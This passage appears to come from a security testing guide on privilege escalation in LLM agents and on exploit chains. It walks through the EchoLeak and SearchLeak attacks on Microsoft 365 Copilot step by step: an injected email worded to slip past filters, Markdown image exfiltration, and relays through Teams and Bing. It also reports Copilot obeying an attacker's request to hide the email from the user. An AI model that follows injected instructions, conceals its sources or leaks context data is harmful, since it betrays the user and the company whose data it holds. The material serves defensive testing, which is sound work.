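*Privilege escalation* means gaining powers beyond those one was granted. The term comes from systems in which every request belongs to an account, and it needs some adjustment for a product in which a sentence in an email can lead to an action. If the send tool mails the user's file to a stranger, the stranger has gained something, but no account at the company has more rights than before. A tester has to work out what the attacker gained and whose limits the attack broke, even though every permission check may have passed.

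### Vertical and horizontal escalation

*Testing for Privilege escalation (OTG-AUTHZ-003)*, from an archived OWASP guide to testing websites, defines privilege escalation as a user getting access to more resources or functions than they are normally allowed, when the application should have prevented it. This usually happens because a flaw makes the application act with more privileges than its developer or administrator intended.

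In *vertical* escalation, someone gains the powers of a more privileged account. PortSwigger's *Access control vulnerabilities and privilege escalation*, a training page on web security, gives the example of an ordinary user who reaches an administration page and can delete other people's accounts. In *horizontal* escalation, someone gains access to the data of another user with the same privileges, as when an employee can read her colleagues' records. Horizontal escalation can lead to vertical escalation. For example, an attacker who captures or resets another user's password gains administrator powers if that user is an administrator.

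OWASP measures escalation by how far it takes attackers beyond what they were already allowed to do. A logged-in user who gains one extra privilege has escalated less than a remote attacker who takes full control of a machine without logging in.

These ideas partly fit the workplace assistant. A colleague whose email gets the assistant to reveal the user's files has escalated horizontally if the two have similar accounts. If the user is the head of payroll, the same email gives the colleague a more senior person's access, which is closer to vertical escalation. Neither term fits an outsider well, because an outsider has no account, but OWASP's measure still works because the outsider started with the ability to put a message in the mailbox and ended up reading files.

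The classical cases also assume that the attacker makes a request and the application fails to check it properly. PortSwigger explains that a website's access control depends on identifying the user and which requests come from that user. The assistant's harness identifies both correctly and still serves the outsider, because the assistant is a confused deputy.

### Three things an attacker can gain

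The most obvious gain is *authority over tools and data*. Suppose a supplier's email gets the assistant to message the user's colleagues in the user's name. The supplier could already write to those colleagues, but only as himself. He has gained the ability to send a message as the user, but his text is still the content of an email that a tool returned, and its influence may end with the session.

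An attacker can also gain *a higher instruction level*. Developers train models to weigh text by the level at which it enters the context: system for the developer's instructions, user for the user's requests and tool for tool output. Suppose the harness copies the subject lines of unread messages into the developer's instructions so that the model knows what is in the mailbox. A subject line written by a stranger then enters at system level. The stranger has gained a higher level even if the model ignores the line, and even if the assistant has no send tool.

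The remaining gain is *longer or wider reach* through stored text. Suppose the assistant keeps notes on the user's preferences and looks them up in every session. A sentence from the supplier's email that gets into the notes can influence answers months after the user has deleted the email. If a whole department shares the notes, the sentence can also influence the answers colleagues get. It doesn't need a higher rank for this, since the notes may come back through a tool at the same level as the original email.

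The email itself also stays in the mailbox, where the search tool might find it a year later. The sender gains no privilege from this, because anyone allowed to write to the mailbox could already leave a message there. Escalation begins when the text reaches a place the sender wasn't allowed to write to.

An attacker can gain authority or rank alone, as the examples show. An attacker can also gain reach alone if the harness copies text into the notes automatically. If the model has to call a tool to save a note, the attacker first needs enough authority to trigger that call. The distinction also matters for repairs, because removing the send tool would take away some of the attacker's authority, but strangers' subject lines would still enter at system level and old notes would still come back.

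### Actions the task did not need

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) formally defines escalation in terms of an agent's actions and bases an access-control framework on that definition. It models the work on a user's query as a series of steps. At each step, an agent reads its context and produces a reply in ordinary language, a set of *invocation actions*, or both. An invocation action is a tool call, including its arguments, or a message to another agent. The work ends when no agent produces any more invocation actions.

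For a query q, let T(q) be the smallest set of invocation actions that fulfils it. An agent escalates its privileges if at any step it produces an action τ such that

τ ∉ T(q)

In words, the agent did something the user's request did not require. If the user asks when a supplier expects to deliver, T(q) might contain a search for the supplier's name and a request to read one message. Opening the payroll folder is outside the set, even if the user is allowed to open it. An action's arguments also determine whether it is in the set. If the user asks the assistant to tell the supplier the agreed delivery date, T(q) contains a message with that date. A message that also gives the company's maximum price is a different action and is outside the set.

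This limit is stricter than an account's permissions. It applies the principle of least privilege to each request, rather than to a user or program as an ordinary permission check does.

The analysis rests on three assumptions:

- The tools come from a trusted developer kit.
- Agents exceed T(q) only when hostile input from outside prompts them to.
- A single agent working alone is trusted, but a system of several agents may include third-party ones with untrusted instructions.

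The attacker knows how the system is built and which tools it has, but cannot alter the model or its actions directly. By going through every type of input and action in their model, Ji and colleagues arrive at five attack vectors:

1. A malicious user puts instructions in the query, which is direct prompt injection.
2. Instructions arrive in a tool's results, which is indirect prompt injection.
3. Instructions arrive in text retrieved from a reference database that an attacker has poisoned.
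4. One agent sends another a message that leads it to misuse its authority, which makes the receiving agent a confused deputy.
5. An unverified third-party agent takes unauthorised actions itself.

An outsider who emails the workplace assistant uses the second vector. The first vector matters more when people with different rights share an agent. Ji and colleagues tested a smart-home agent that guests could leave messages with, but that only the owner could ask to open the front door. Even a model trained to resist injection could be led to open the door when a guest's instruction was in the same context as the owner's request. They conclude that such a system has to keep different users' contexts separate.

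The main difficulty with the definition is that nobody knows T(q) in advance. Ji and colleagues call it "oracle-defined", meaning that an all-knowing judge would have to supply it. A request such as "deal with my mail" has no obvious smallest set of actions, and some requests have several. For example, the delivery date might be in an email or a file, and searching either could be enough. Taken literally, the definition also counts an unnecessary but harmless search as escalation. The second assumption excludes an agent's own mistakes, which removes most such cases, but a tester then has to show that hostile text caused the action.

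The definition also mostly leaves out rank and reach. If the harness itself copies a stranger's subject line into the developer's instructions or saves an email in the notes, no agent has taken an action, so the definition doesn't count it as escalation. If the model calls a tool to save the note, the call counts, but the definition doesn't distinguish a note that lasts an hour from one that lasts a year.

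### What an instruction level is worth

The operating system enforces an account's permissions, but whether a model respects an instruction's level depends on its training. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains how the company ranks instructions in its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. Each policy and instruction has an authority level, and when two conflict, the model should follow the one with higher authority. Users and developers can't override the hard rules at the top, but they can override defaults lower down. For example, a user who asks the model to "roast" them will normally get insults, despite a default policy against abuse.

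Models differ widely in how reliably they follow such a ranking. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) ran 32 model configurations five times each through tests that included 2,323 scenarios with conflicting instructions. In some, the user asked for something the system instructions had forbidden, such as using a particular word. In others, a tool returned text containing an instruction the user had not given. On average, the models followed the system's instructions over the user's 84.6% of the time, and the user's over the tool's 69.6% of the time. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%.

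The lower figure matters more for the assistant, since outside mail enters at tool level. When the conflicting instruction came from a tool, the models were better on average at refusing unauthorised tool calls and disclosures than at keeping to the task and reporting facts accurately. So a stranger's email is probably more likely to make the assistant distort a summary than send a message. The scenarios came from templates and did not adapt to each model's weaknesses, so a determined attacker could do better than these averages suggest.

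The benchmark does not show how much an attacker gains by moving the same text up a level. The two groups of scenarios test partly different requirements, so the gap of 15 percentage points between them could have other causes.

### Content, role and scope

The harness decides the level at which each piece of text enters. In Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, a context source has three properties:

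- Its *content* is the text that the harness copies into the context.
- Its *role* is the instruction level at which the text enters.
- Its *scope* is where the text applies, which may be one session, one project or all of a user's projects.

For the workplace assistant, an email that the search tool returns has the tool role and session scope. The developer's instructions have the system role and apply everywhere. The notes file applies to all the user's work, and the maker chooses the file's role, perhaps without thinking of this as a security decision.

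Li and colleagues define two classes of *context privilege escalation*. In *message-role* escalation, attacker-controlled text moves from one source to another with a higher role. In *cross-scope* escalation, it moves to a source with a wider or more lasting scope. In both classes, the copy may be exact or only similar. The classes correspond to the gains in rank and reach, and one movement can belong to both, as when text from an email gets into notes that the harness loads at system level.

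Li and colleagues studied 12 agent harnesses, mostly used for programming, including OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. They considered attackers who control outside content, such as a web page, and attackers who supply an add-on. Ji and colleagues assume trusted tools, so their analysis doesn't cover the second group. Li and colleagues describe 16 attack vectors. Seven concern the sources a harness loads, two the tags that mark where each piece of text begins and ends, and seven the rules for selecting and processing sources.

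To find the sources, they had an LLM analyse each harness's code and then checked its findings by experiment. Their tool put random marker text in a source, ran the harness and looked for the marker in the request sent to the model. The marker's position in the request showed the role. To find the scope, the tool launched the harness twice in one project and once in another. A source had user-wide scope if its marker appeared all three times, and project scope if the marker appeared only in the two launches from the same project.

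The analysis identified 463 sources and verified 282 of them, between 15 and 41 per harness. Most of the others contained text that an outsider could not freely change. Of the verified sources, 183 (65%) entered at system level, 60 at user level, 30 at tool level and nine as the model's own earlier output. Only 27 were limited to one session. The inventory is good but incomplete, as the tool found 66 of the 72 sources that the researchers listed by hand in Codex and Gemini CLI.

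The harnesses ranked similar text differently. Many load a file of standing instructions from the project folder. Codex and Claude Code give this file the user role, but six others, including Cline and OpenClaw, give it the system role. The rank of any text that gets into the file therefore depends on which product the user runs, and the user may have no way of knowing that rank.

Li and colleagues describe all 282 sources as vulnerable. The marker test shows only that text placed in a source will reach the model, which is also true of text in a legitimate settings file. A source is vulnerable when text from a less trusted place can get into it, so the tests of whether text can move between sources are better evidence.

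For these tests, they listed every pair of verified sources where moving text from one to the other would raise its role, its scope or both. This gave 1,761 candidate paths, of which 940 would raise only the role, 640 only the scope and 181 both. They put a harmless instruction in the lower source, ran the agent, removed the original text and ran the agent again on an unrelated task. With GPT-5.5, the harness loaded the moved text in the second run on 1,315 paths (75%), and the agent also followed it on 1,034 (59%). With GPT-5.4 mini, the agent followed it on 58%.

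The two models have nearly equal overall figures, but their results can differ widely within one harness. In Claude Code, the agent followed the moved text on 61% of paths with Claude Opus 4.6 and 96% with GPT-5.4 mini. The researchers put the text in the lower source themselves, so these rates don't show how often an outsider would succeed. They also used a simple instruction, and a skilled attacker might write one that worked on more paths.

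Li and colleagues reported their findings to the vendors or maintainers of all 12 harnesses. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged them, and Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline released new versions to reduce the threat, so the figures may no longer apply to those three products. The researchers want vendors to publish a list of each harness's context sources, with the role and scope of each. The makers of the workplace assistant could write such a list as part of their threat model.

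### When the label is wrong

Better training can make a model follow the ranking more reliably, but it helps only if the labels are correct. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the labels are often wrong, because a harness can lose track of where text came from when it rebuilds the context for a new model call.

Suppose the workplace assistant has had a long conversation with its user, and the harness replaces the older messages with a summary to save space. One of those messages was an email from a supplier saying that invoices should now go to a new address. In the summary this becomes "Invoices go to the new address", and the harness labels the summary as the user's message, so the supplier's request now looks like the user's own decision. If the model sends an invoice there, it has followed the ranking as its developer trained it to.

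He and colleagues compare two levels for each piece of text. The *origin level* is the level at which the text first entered the agent, and it never changes. The *assigned level* is the one that the harness gives the text each time it builds a context. Escalation has occurred when the assigned level is higher than the origin level. They use three levels:

tool < user < system-effective

The "system-effective" level covers everything above the user's ordinary messages. It has that name because text at this level can restrict what the model does for the user without necessarily overriding the harness's core instructions. In the invoice example, the origin level is tool and the assigned level is user.

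All six coding-agent harnesses that He and colleagues tested were vulnerable to this kind of escalation. In one comparison, the same model refused a dangerous request at tool level but carried it out at user level. This is only one case, but it is more direct evidence of how rank affects compliance than the benchmark averages are.

The loss of provenance also affects *permission reviewers*, separate models that some harnesses use to decide whether a proposed action may go ahead. A reviewer reads the conversation to see what the user asked for. In one test, a reviewer correctly rated an action as high risk but approved it because it mistook text from another source for the user's explicit consent. A reviewer that relies on the same false label as the first model is not an independent check.

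In ordinary prompt injection, hostile text keeps its tool-level label, even if it imitates text from a higher level. A developer can train a model to resist it, because the correct label is still in the context. Once the harness replaces that label, the model has no reliable way to recover it. The model can still refuse a request because of its content, and some models did refuse openly harmful instructions even at the highest level. But that gives little protection against an instruction like the one about invoices, which would be reasonable if it came from the user.

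Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 requirement that every request have a source the system can identify foolproofly therefore applies to stored and copied text as well as to tool calls. If a harness records the sender when an email arrives but drops the name when it summarises the email, it meets the requirement only for the first model call.

### Whose privilege was exceeded?

The concept is harder to apply when the assistant reads only files that its user may open, but an outsider still learns what is in them. Suppose the user asks the assistant to compare a supplier's offer, which is in an email, with the company's contract, which is in the file store. The email also contains an injected instruction that causes the assistant to leak text from the contract to the supplier through the web address of a picture in its answer.

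The user was allowed to read the contract. The assistant works with the user's permissions and opened only what the user could have opened. The display is allowed to load pictures. All three would therefore pass a permission check.

The supplier was allowed only to email the user, but he has now read part of a confidential contract. He exceeded his privileges without sending the company's software any request that it could have refused. This is privilege escalation by OWASP's definition, if "user" can include someone without an account.

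The answer is less clear under Ji and colleagues' definition. The comparison required the assistant to read both documents, so both tool calls are in T(q). The picture is in the model's reply, which is not an invocation action, so on a literal reading no escalation took place. An analyst can fix this by modelling the display as a tool and the loading of the picture as a call to it, which would then be outside T(q), but only if they have noticed that the display can send data out. If the injected instruction had made the assistant open an unrelated payroll file, that call would have counted as escalation under the definition, even if nothing had leaked.

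The disclosure was privilege escalation even though the user was free to show the supplier the contract, because she never decided to. She had only asked for a comparison. If she had told the assistant to send him the contract, he would have received the same text without any escalation. The two cases differ in who directed the disclosure, which a check of file permissions cannot show.

The leak also resembles what Ji and colleagues call *collusion* between phone apps. One app can read private data but has no internet access, another has internet access but cannot read the data, and together they can send the data out. The assistant's context connects its file tool and display in the same way, although neither is malicious.

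Naming the right party in a report affects how the owner fixes the flaw. An owner who reads that the assistant had too much access to files may tighten the file permissions. That would have stopped this leak only if the user had also lost access to a contract she needs for her work. An owner who reads that the sender of an email could read the contract will look for how the text got out.

The supplier might also receive contract text because the model made a mistake, without any injected instruction. Ji and colleagues' assumptions exclude that case, and calling it an attack would be misleading. A tester should still report it, because the text has left the company and an attacker could use the same route.

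### What to record for each gain

OWASP advises website testers to note every function that creates, shows or deletes information, then try each one as a different user. For the assistant, a "different user" includes anyone whose text can reach its context. A tester can list the assistant's tools and its display, then try to trigger each one with text from an outsider, a colleague and the user. The tester needs to record the results slightly differently depending on what the attacker gained.

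| Gain | Starting point to record | Result to record |
|---|---|---|
| Authority over tools and data | What the sender could already read and do | Each action with its arguments, the account whose permissions the harness used, whether the user's task needed the action, and what the sender received or changed |
| Higher instruction level | The level at which the text first entered | The level of the text in each later model call, and whether the model followed it |
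| Longer or wider reach | The session, project and user for which the text first appeared | Where the harness stored the text, which later sessions and users received it, and whether deleting the original removed it |

When testing whether an outsider can gain authority, the tester should report failed attempts as well as successful ones. If the assistant tried to send an unauthorised message and the harness blocked it, the model was vulnerable to the attack but the outsider gained nothing. Recording only "injection successful" would hide the fact that the harness worked.

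A tester should determine the instruction level of a text from the actual requests sent to the model. He et al. warn against inferring the level from a file's name or type, because the same text can enter at tool level in one situation and at a higher level in another. The tester should also record separately whether the text reached the higher level and whether the model obeyed it, because obedience may change with the next model, but the harness will keep assigning the wrong level until someone changes it.

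To test reach, a tester can adapt Li and colleagues' three launches. After the first session, the tester starts another for the same user in the same project, one in a different project and, if people share any storage, one for a colleague. Random marker text makes exact copies easy to find without a harmful instruction, but it won't reliably survive a summary. In the invoice example, a marker in the supplier's email could easily disappear while the new address remained. The tester therefore also has to read what the harness stored and look for the meaning of the original text.

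## How do small flaws combine into a full compromise?

An *exploit chain* is a sequence of weaknesses in which each step supplies what the next one needs. For example, an outsider who gets a sentence into an AI product's context gains little if the model ignores it, or if nothing the model writes can leave the company. The sentence becomes dangerous when other weaknesses lead the model to follow it and let its output leave the company. A company can therefore lose confidential files to someone who uses several minor flaws in the right order, even if its list of findings contains no serious ones.

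### Preconditions and results

Each step of an attack has *preconditions*, which must be true before the step can work, and *results*, which are true once it has worked. Suppose the makers of the workplace assistant have tightened its security, so that it now asks the user before sending mail and its display loads pictures only from the company's own servers. A red team tests this version and reports four findings, all rated minor.

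| Finding | Precondition | Result | Reason for the minor rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside mail enters the same context as private files | The outsider knows the user's email address | The outsider's text is next to confidential text in one model call | Reading mail is the assistant's job and discloses nothing |
| The model sometimes follows instructions in a mail | The outsider's text is in the context | The outsider influences the answer | Only the user sees the answer |
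| The display loads pictures from company servers without asking | The outsider influences the answer | The user's browser sends a company server a request that contains text from the answer | The request stays inside the company |
| The company's preview server fetches any web address it receives | A browser inside the company sends it a request | The preview server contacts an outside site | The preview server holds no confidential data |

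Each rating is reasonable for that finding alone, but each relies on a protection that another finding removes. The model's following of instructions seems harmless because only the user sees the answer, but loading a picture sends part of that answer elsewhere. Picture requests go only to company servers, which makes them seem harmless too, but the preview server forwards them. An outsider who sends one email can combine all four weaknesses to get a line from a private contract. Nobody rated that outcome because it was not one of the findings.

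The bookkeeping is simple. Let K₀ be the set of everything the attacker knows or can do at the start. If all the preconditions of step i are in Kᵢ₋₁, the attacker can carry out the step and add its results to the set:

Kᵢ = Kᵢ₋₁ ∪ results(i), if preconditions(i) ⊆ Kᵢ₋₁

The attack succeeds once the goal is in the set. In the example, K₀ contains only the user's email address, so the outsider has to start with the mailbox. Trying the preview server first would fail, because it accepts requests only from inside the company.

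A defender can stop this path by blocking any result that a later step needs. If the preview server refuses outside addresses, the contract text stays inside the company's network. But the model can still write an ordinary link to an outside site, and a user who clicks it makes the outside request that the server refused. In an attack tree, the steps of a chain go under an AND node, and different ways of getting the same result go under an OR node. Blocking one step protects the company only if the attacker has no other way to get that step's result.

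### EchoLeak: from an email to a leaked file

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research group of Aim Security, found a chain much like this one in Microsoft 365 Copilot and called it EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' own account. INCIBE's Spanish record, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), is named after the flaw's number in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities and gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Copilot answers employees' questions about their work by searching their mail, files and chats for relevant text and adding it to the context, a design called *retrieval-augmented generation*.

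The attacker only had to email an employee. Aim Labs called the attack *zero-click* because the employee did not have to click on anything. But the employee did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public accounts, lists occasional use of Copilot among the attack's conditions.

Only employees could open Copilot, but outsiders could still get instructions to the model because Copilot also read the mailbox, and anyone could send email to it. An email could affect Copilot only if Copilot retrieved it, so Aim Labs wrote a long one that matched questions on many office subjects. In their demonstration, Copilot retrieved it for various questions. This put the outsider's text in the same context as the company's internal documents without any permission check failing.

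Microsoft had filters to detect prompt injections before they reached the model, but these could work only if an injection looked different from ordinary mail. Aim Labs worded the email as a request to the employee and never mentioned an AI, so it looked like any office email that asks its reader to do something. Ravia adds that such filters are hard to train because few good collections of real injections exist. Once past the filters, the text led the model to select the most sensitive information in its context and write it into the answer. The outsider could now decide what the answer contained, but only the employee, who was already entitled to the information, could see it.

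Ravia calls this an *LLM scope violation*, in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares the model to a Unix program that runs with its owner's privileges no matter who starts it. Hardy's compiler was the same kind of confused deputy. Ravia hopes a narrower name than "prompt injection" will help engineers build narrower defences, as the name "stack overflow" did for one kind of buffer overflow.

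The outsider still needed a way to get the information out. A filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers so that an employee couldn't click on one that carried data away. But Copilot wrote its answers in Markdown, a notation for formatted text that has several ways to write a link. The filter missed some of them, and the display still turned those into working links. Aim Labs then had a complete chain that needed one click from the employee.

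An employee might hesitate to click a link, so the researchers looked for an attack that needed no click. The link filter had the same gap for images, which browsers normally load automatically, and the workplace assistant's display loads them automatically too. The browser would therefore try to send the information even if the employee clicked nothing, but it blocked the connection to the attacker's server.

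The browser refused because of a *content security policy*, a web page's list of the servers the browser may load content from. Copilot's list for pictures had more than two dozen distinct entries, mostly for Microsoft services. Such a list protects data only if the approved servers don't pass it on, and some of Microsoft's approved services would fetch an outside address on request. Aim Labs first found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but it worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They then found one in Teams, Microsoft's chat service, that needed no invitation. The browser contacted Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams contacted the attacker's server and passed on the stolen information.

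Another safeguard, which was not part of the attack path, also failed. Copilot normally names the sources of an answer, which might have alerted the employee to a strange email. In the email, the attacker asked the reader not to mention the email, and Copilot complied. Reddy and Gujral think the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or picture.

The attack disclosed data but did not alter any, although Ravia describes the outcome as a complete compromise of Copilot's "data integrity". It also did not give the attacker control of the employee's account. It was still serious, because the attacker could obtain anything in the model's context, including the chat history and retrieved documents. Ravia publishes no success rate, so it is unclear how often Copilot would have retrieved such an email and followed its instructions, though the attacker could have sent more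 than one.

### Three endings for the same chain

Aim Labs found three ways to finish the attack. The employee could click a link, the browser could load a picture through SharePoint, or it could load one through Teams. All three depended on the mixed context, the missed injection and the incomplete link filter. If Microsoft had closed only the Teams route, it would have ended the zero-click version but left the other two. Completing the link filter would have stopped all three as Aim Labs built them.

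Reddy and Gujral tabulate which defences would stop which steps. According to the table, a stricter content security policy would stop the zero-click leak, but separating outside text from internal text would not. Elsewhere they write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses mail from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where the nearest defence, using only internal sources by default, also fails to stop the zero-click leak. The table is theoretical, because although they call some of its entries test results, their limitations section says they ran no experiments. The sentence about unknown senders is more convincing than the table, because an email that never enters the context cannot contribute to any later step.

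Google had already removed one step of the EchoLeak chain from its Gemini assistant. According to a Google statement quoted by the security vendor Checkmarx, Gemini does not display pictures from outside addresses, so EchoLeak's picture step does not apply to it. That stops the automatic leak, but links that the user has to click need a separate defence.

### Five months to repair

Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft first attempted a fix in April but found further security issues around the flaw in May. Reddy and Gujral date the full repair to May. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers did not have to install anything. Aim Labs waited for the repair before publishing its research on 11 June, the same day Microsoft published its advisory.

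Gruss, of Aim Security, told Fortune that five months was on the very high side for fixing a flaw like this. He thought this was partly because it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the flaw to them. The chain passed through mail retrieval, an injection filter, a link filter, a browser policy and a Teams service. Different teams probably maintain some of these, and each could have thought another team was responsible for the problem.

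Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak against a real target. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it, and Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that there was no evidence of attacks on customers. Victims would probably not have noticed an attack, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence that none happened. Microsoft was in a better position to know, because the stolen data would have passed through its services, but it has not published how it checked.

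Ravia writes that, to the best of Aim Labs' knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations at risk. Both statements imply that a typical customer was exposed.

### SearchLeak: the same family of products a year later

In July 2025, a month after the disclosure, Microsoft (2025) described its defences against indirect prompt injection. These included filters, marking of untrusted text, requests for the user's consent, and "deterministic blocking" of known ways to exfiltrate data. Deterministic blocking means ordinary software enforces a fixed rule, whatever the model does. It does not block routes that nobody has listed.

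*SearchLeak*, published by the data security company Varonis on 15 June 2026, describes a chain of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search, which searches an organisation's mail, calendars and files. The attacker sent the victim a link to the genuine Microsoft service, which link filters were unlikely to flag, according to The Next Web. If the victim clicked the link, the attacker could receive data from the victim's mailbox without the victim doing anything more.

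Web addresses can carry search terms, so that a link opens a page of results. The link in SearchLeak carried instructions instead, and Copilot followed them as soon as the page opened. Copilot treated text in the search field as if the user had typed it, although anyone who writes a link can fill in that field. Varonis calls this *parameter-to-prompt injection*. Its researchers had earlier found the same weakness in the consumer version of Copilot, in an attack they called Reprompt, and were surprised to find it in the enterprise product as well.

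EchoLeak's attacker had to wait for the victim to ask a question that caused Copilot to retrieve the email. In SearchLeak, the attacker put the question in a link, and Copilot searched the victim's mailbox for the answer. The model then wrote a response containing an image whose URL included the search results. At this stage the attacker could search with the victim's permissions but could not yet see the results.

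Microsoft had a safeguard against such pictures. It wrapped the answer in formatting that tells a browser to show any web code as plain text. But Copilot displayed its answer piece by piece while the model was still writing, and Microsoft applied the safeguard only to the finished answer. The browser fetched the picture before the safeguard neutralised the code. Programmers call this a *race condition*, in which the outcome depends on which of two events happens first.

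The content security policy still stopped the browser from loading pictures from the attacker's server, but it allowed Bing, Microsoft's search engine. When someone searches Bing by picture, its servers fetch the picture from whatever address they receive. Varonis used this service as a relay, as Aim Labs had used Teams. Web security specialists call the flaw *server-side request forgery*, because an outsider gets a server to make a request for them. Varonis points out that this type of flaw has been familiar for more than a decade.

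Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 4 June as CVE-2026-42824, is the company's own account and is much shorter than the discoverer's. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, reported no exploitation, and said that it had already fully mitigated the flaw and customers did not need to act. The severity score was 6.5, well below EchoLeak's, and the scoring details show that the attack required user action. The advisory describes the whole chain as command injection and does not mention the late safeguard or the relay.

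Varonis demonstrated the leak with the subject line of an email. It also lists message text, meeting notes and salary information among the data at risk, since Copilot could search everything the victim could read. Some services put security codes in subject lines, so an attacker might use a leaked code to get into the victim's account on another service. The result of SearchLeak could then be a precondition for a different chain.

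### Which links came back

The two chains ended in nearly the same way. In both, Copilot had the same access as the employee using it, the browser loaded an image automatically, and an approved Microsoft service fetched an outside address. The list of approved servers that Ravia published in 2025 already included Bing. This doesn't prove that Bing would have worked as a relay then, but anyone reviewing the list after EchoLeak had good reason to check what each service on it would fetch.

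Both chains also got past a check on the model's output, but for different reasons. EchoLeak's link filter missed some ways of writing a link, while SearchLeak's safeguard acted after the browser had already responded. A more complete link filter would not have prevented SearchLeak, and applying SearchLeak's safeguard sooner might not have stopped a harmful link that EchoLeak's filter failed to recognise. The entry points also differed. SearchLeak's instructions arrived in the search field, so a filter on incoming mail would not have examined them.

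Varonis writes that every step in its chain was necessary, and that without parameter-to-prompt injection an attacker could not have put web code of their choosing into the answer. This is true of the path Varonis tested, but it may be too strong as a general claim. A year earlier, EchoLeak had used an email to put a harmful image into an answer. If an emailed injection could still get past Microsoft's filters in 2026, it would have achieved the same result as the crafted link, and the attacker could then have used the late safeguard and the Bing relay to complete the attack. Varonis does not report trying this, and Microsoft may have blocked that route after EchoLeak. In any chain, an attacker can replace one weakness with another that produces the same result.

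Images can carry data out of other companies' chatbots as well as Microsoft's. The programmer Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, describes this as a common form of attack on chatbots with access to private information. His collection had reached 45 posts by July 2026. That count reflects how often one writer covered the subject, not how often attacks happen, but it shows that image loading belongs in the threat model of any assistant that displays formatted answers.

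### A server takeover without a prompt

An attacker can also compromise an AI product without influencing the model. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, published in August 2025 by the cloud security company Wiz, describes a chain of flaws in NVIDIA's open-source Triton Inference Server, which receives requests over a network, runs an AI model on them and returns the results.

Triton's component for models written in Python consists of two processes that exchange data through *shared memory*, an area of memory that both can read and write. Each area has a unique name. Triton also let customers use their own shared memory, so that large inputs and outputs didn't have to travel over the network. A customer gave Triton an area's name, and Triton read from that area or wrote to it.

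The chain began when an unusually large request caused an error. Triton sent back an error message containing the full name of the Python component's private memory area. The name alone gave no access to any data, and Wiz describes the leak as minor.

The name was useful to an attacker because Triton did not check whether customers owned the areas they named. If an attacker supplied the private area's name, Triton would treat that area as the attacker's own. The area's only protection was that outsiders were not supposed to know its name. The attacker could then use ordinary requests to read and change the data that Triton used to control its own work. Wiz says an attacker could corrupt that data to run code on the server and take it over.

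Wiz did not publish the details of the last step, so outsiders could not check it from the report, but NVIDIA accepted the findings. Wiz reported the chain on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA released a patched version and three CVE identifiers on 4 August. According to Dataconomy (2025), one of the Wiz researchers said there was no evidence of exploitation.

NVIDIA rated two of the three flaws as high severity and one as medium, according to SecurityWeek. The Hacker News (2025) gives the two high-severity flaws scores of 8.1 and 7.5, and the one scored 7.5 appears to be the leak in the error message. The Triton chain therefore shows how one weakness can provide what an attacker needs to exploit another, but it is weaker evidence that people overlook chains because every part has a low rating.

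The model behaved correctly throughout, yet an attacker could have stolen it, read its users' data and changed the answers it gave other people. At first, the attacker would have needed no hidden way to get data out, because Triton returned the results directly to whoever sent the requests.

Repairing the path that Wiz had found did not remove every route to the same private memory, and other researchers soon reported more weaknesses in that area of the program. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server LoadFromSharedMemory Out-Of-Bounds Read Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), an August advisory, describes another flaw in the handling of shared memory. On its own the flaw only leaked information, but according to the advisory, an attacker could combine it with others to run code with the highest privileges. In September, NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025)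 described a flaw that let an attacker identify and access the Python component's shared memory and possibly crash the server.

### How much one leaked number can be worth

NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database, describes two weaknesses that an attacker could chain together in vLLM, a program that serves large language models. An invalid image caused an error message that revealed a memory address. A separate component for decoding pictures had a buffer overflow, which an attacker could use to run code if they knew where certain things were in memory. The leaked address could help them work out those locations.

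Operating systems make this hard by placing a program's data at unpredictable positions in memory, a defence called *address space layout randomisation*. According to the NVD description, the leaked address reduced the number of possible positions from about four billion to about eight. If all positions are equally likely, an attacker's first guess then has about a one in eight chance of being right.

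The leaked address alone revealed no user's data and gave no access to anything. But without it, the overflow would nearly always have failed, and a wrong guess at the address typically crashes the program, which the owner might notice. In an attack tree, the figure for the overflow should therefore be the chance of exploiting it *after* the leak.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), an advisory from 2 February, says the attacker could start the attack by sending a video URL to a server running a video model, and that a default installation did not require a login. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw critical because an attacker could take over the system without a login or any action by a user. The developers fixed it in vLLM 0.14.1. The overflow was in an image decoder that vLLM used through OpenCV and FFmpeg, two widely used media components. FFmpeg was also the outdated component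 that Microsoft's red team found in its video service.

### The assumption behind the chains

In all four chains, one part of the system accepted something from another part it trusted without checking who had determined the content. Copilot's model treated text in an employee's context as part of the employee's work, even when an outsider had written it. The approved Microsoft services treated a request from an employee's browser as legitimate, even when an attacker had chosen the address in it. Triton accepted the name of a memory area without checking whom the area belonged to, and vLLM passed an error message from another component directly to an unknown user.

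Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation covers these cases, but not every flaw comes from a missing check. The overflow in vLLM's image decoder was a programming mistake that could have occurred in a system with good checks everywhere else. In the table, "authority borrowed" means the permissions the attacker used without being granted them.

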